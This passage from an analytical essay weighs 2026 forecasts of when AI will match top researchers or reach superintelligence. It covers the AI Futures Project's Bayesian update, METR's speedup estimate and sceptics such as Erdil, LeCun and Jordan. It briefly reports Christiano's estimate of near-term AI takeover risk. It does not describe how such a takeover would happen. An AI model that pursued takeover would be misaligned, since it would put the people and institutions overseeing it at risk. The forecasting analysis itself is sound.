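Forecasts also differ because they are about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes when AI gains an ability from when it affects the physical world and when people can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, defines two useful milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). One is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The other is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

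The table also includes a forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, from 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The forecasts by Patel and his guests Christiano and Ege Erdil come from Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and two of his interviews, including *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

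| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Hassabis | AGI, at close to human level | 2028 or 2029 |
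| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Whether early superintelligence leads to early catastrophe depends on premise 4, that systems with such ability are dangerous. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover also depends on that premise, so it is separate from his one in three. He told Patel that the risk in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

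### Narrow models and a short wait

Patel shows that a forecaster can accept much of the deflationary case and still expect superintelligence soon. He calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" and thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

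Patel changed his mind because of progress in mathematics. In about three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models.

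Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, uses the transformer as his main historical example, arguing that people could have invented it two years earlier. Before 2017 many researchers had recognized the value of attention, a mechanism that passes information between distant parts of a text. If he is right, one of the most important advances in AI was largely a new combination of known parts, which even the recombination version of the interpolation reading allows. But it is easier to see which parts belong together once someone has combined them, and the next important advance may not be of the same kind.

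Patel also cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. Both figures show that researchers rely on AI much more than before, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

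One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can't simply be set to improve a score, because much of the work is finding a score worth improving. Patel answers that researchers already have good ones, such as loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. The more informative measures are harder to use. Loss is available at every step of training, but it is less informative than the relativity test. Passing that test would be a strong sign of originality, but it might give no useful feedback until a model was close to passing.

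Patel's forecast also depends on a large further acceleration. He expects AI that is good at research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into a single year. That would be six times the old pace, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is about twice the old one.

### An update in practice

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of that estimate. By METR's figures, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI's own contribution is

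2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% in the group's model, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member.

Lifland and colleagues responded with a Bayesian update. Their model generates many possible courses of AI progress, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. That halfway date was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

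When a model assigns such a low probability to something that then happens, the model itself may be wrong, and then the few trajectories that happen to fit are a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for mistakes in its assumptions but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. At the two ends of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 or 2.1, and the lower figure would have been much less surprising.

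Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, which appeared shortly before the company offered its shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's motive to look impressive is a reason for caution, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong. A forecaster who can't examine the redacted evidence should therefore revise their timing estimate less than one who can.

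Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He also asks why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He has a point, because under Bayes' rule, evidence that someone already expected should barely change their forecast. The report should mostly have changed the forecasts of people who had doubted the companies.

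The group's record gives reason to expect further revisions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August their timelines shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The large change came three months later. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) puts the members' dates for AI that beats top experts between September 2027 and September 2028. Their dates had moved later during 2025.

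Other forecasters have also lengthened their timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought models to a 50% success rate by August on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Models didn't reach that level, although the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Forecasters have to update on evidence in both directions, and for a while in 2025 the evidence favored a longer wait.

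### Capable models and a long wait

Someone can also expect a lot from today's methods and still predict a long wait. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, yet he thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Nobody who held the strict interpolation reading would expect such success at games, because the ones on Steam are so varied.

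Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI research without more computing power or more data from the real world. Erdil told Patel that the question is whether this feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement or stall early. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it would continue. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI has automated the research.

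A simple model shows why they find it hard to settle this. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round that is r times as large. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The size of the total speedup depends on r, whether or not models memorize. With r = 0.5, the whole process yields twice the gain of the first round, and with r = 0.9 it yields ten times that gain. With r = 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and the process continues until something outside the model stops it. A small difference in r therefore separates a modest speedup from an explosion, and an estimate as rough as METR's can't distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. If computing power for experiments is scarce, r will probably fall as researchers use up the ideas that take little of it to test.

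### Doubts about language models and about superintelligence

LeCun's objection concerns what language models are. He considers them useful but thinks they won't lead to real intelligence, because they handle sequences of symbols well without understanding the physical world. According to Dina, he left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion. If he is right, larger language models alone won't produce general intelligence. That wouldn't mean general intelligence is far off, since his own approach or another might succeed, and a language model that is good at programming could help develop it.

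Chollet's position is closer to the evidence on reasoning training. In a talk abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) states that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute this, because the models that earned them had also been trained with reinforcement learning. But because the claim is only about pretraining, it is limited evidence against short timelines. Neither this statement nor his remark about progress on ARC-AGI-3 gives a date, and someone could accept both and agree with either Patel or Erdil.

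Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the terms of the debate. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview with *Libération*, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one. He says Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, argues that people understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what many copies learn so that growth becomes exponential. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be right about the brain, but the forecasts of Patel and the AI Futures Project don't depend on that step. They start from the measured progress of AI systems that weren't built by copying the brain.

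Jordan's economic doubts are more relevant to premise 3, that dangerous ability will arrive soon and at an affordable cost. He expects many companies to run open Chinese models themselves rather than pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and he doubts that a personal assistant can justify such massive spending. He also thinks children will still want a human teacher. Reluctant customers would slow the spread of AI through the economy, but a laboratory can automate its own research without them as long as investors cover the cost. Jordan thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could collapse. If investors came to agree with him, they might stop funding the next training runs, even if the models were as capable as their makers hope.
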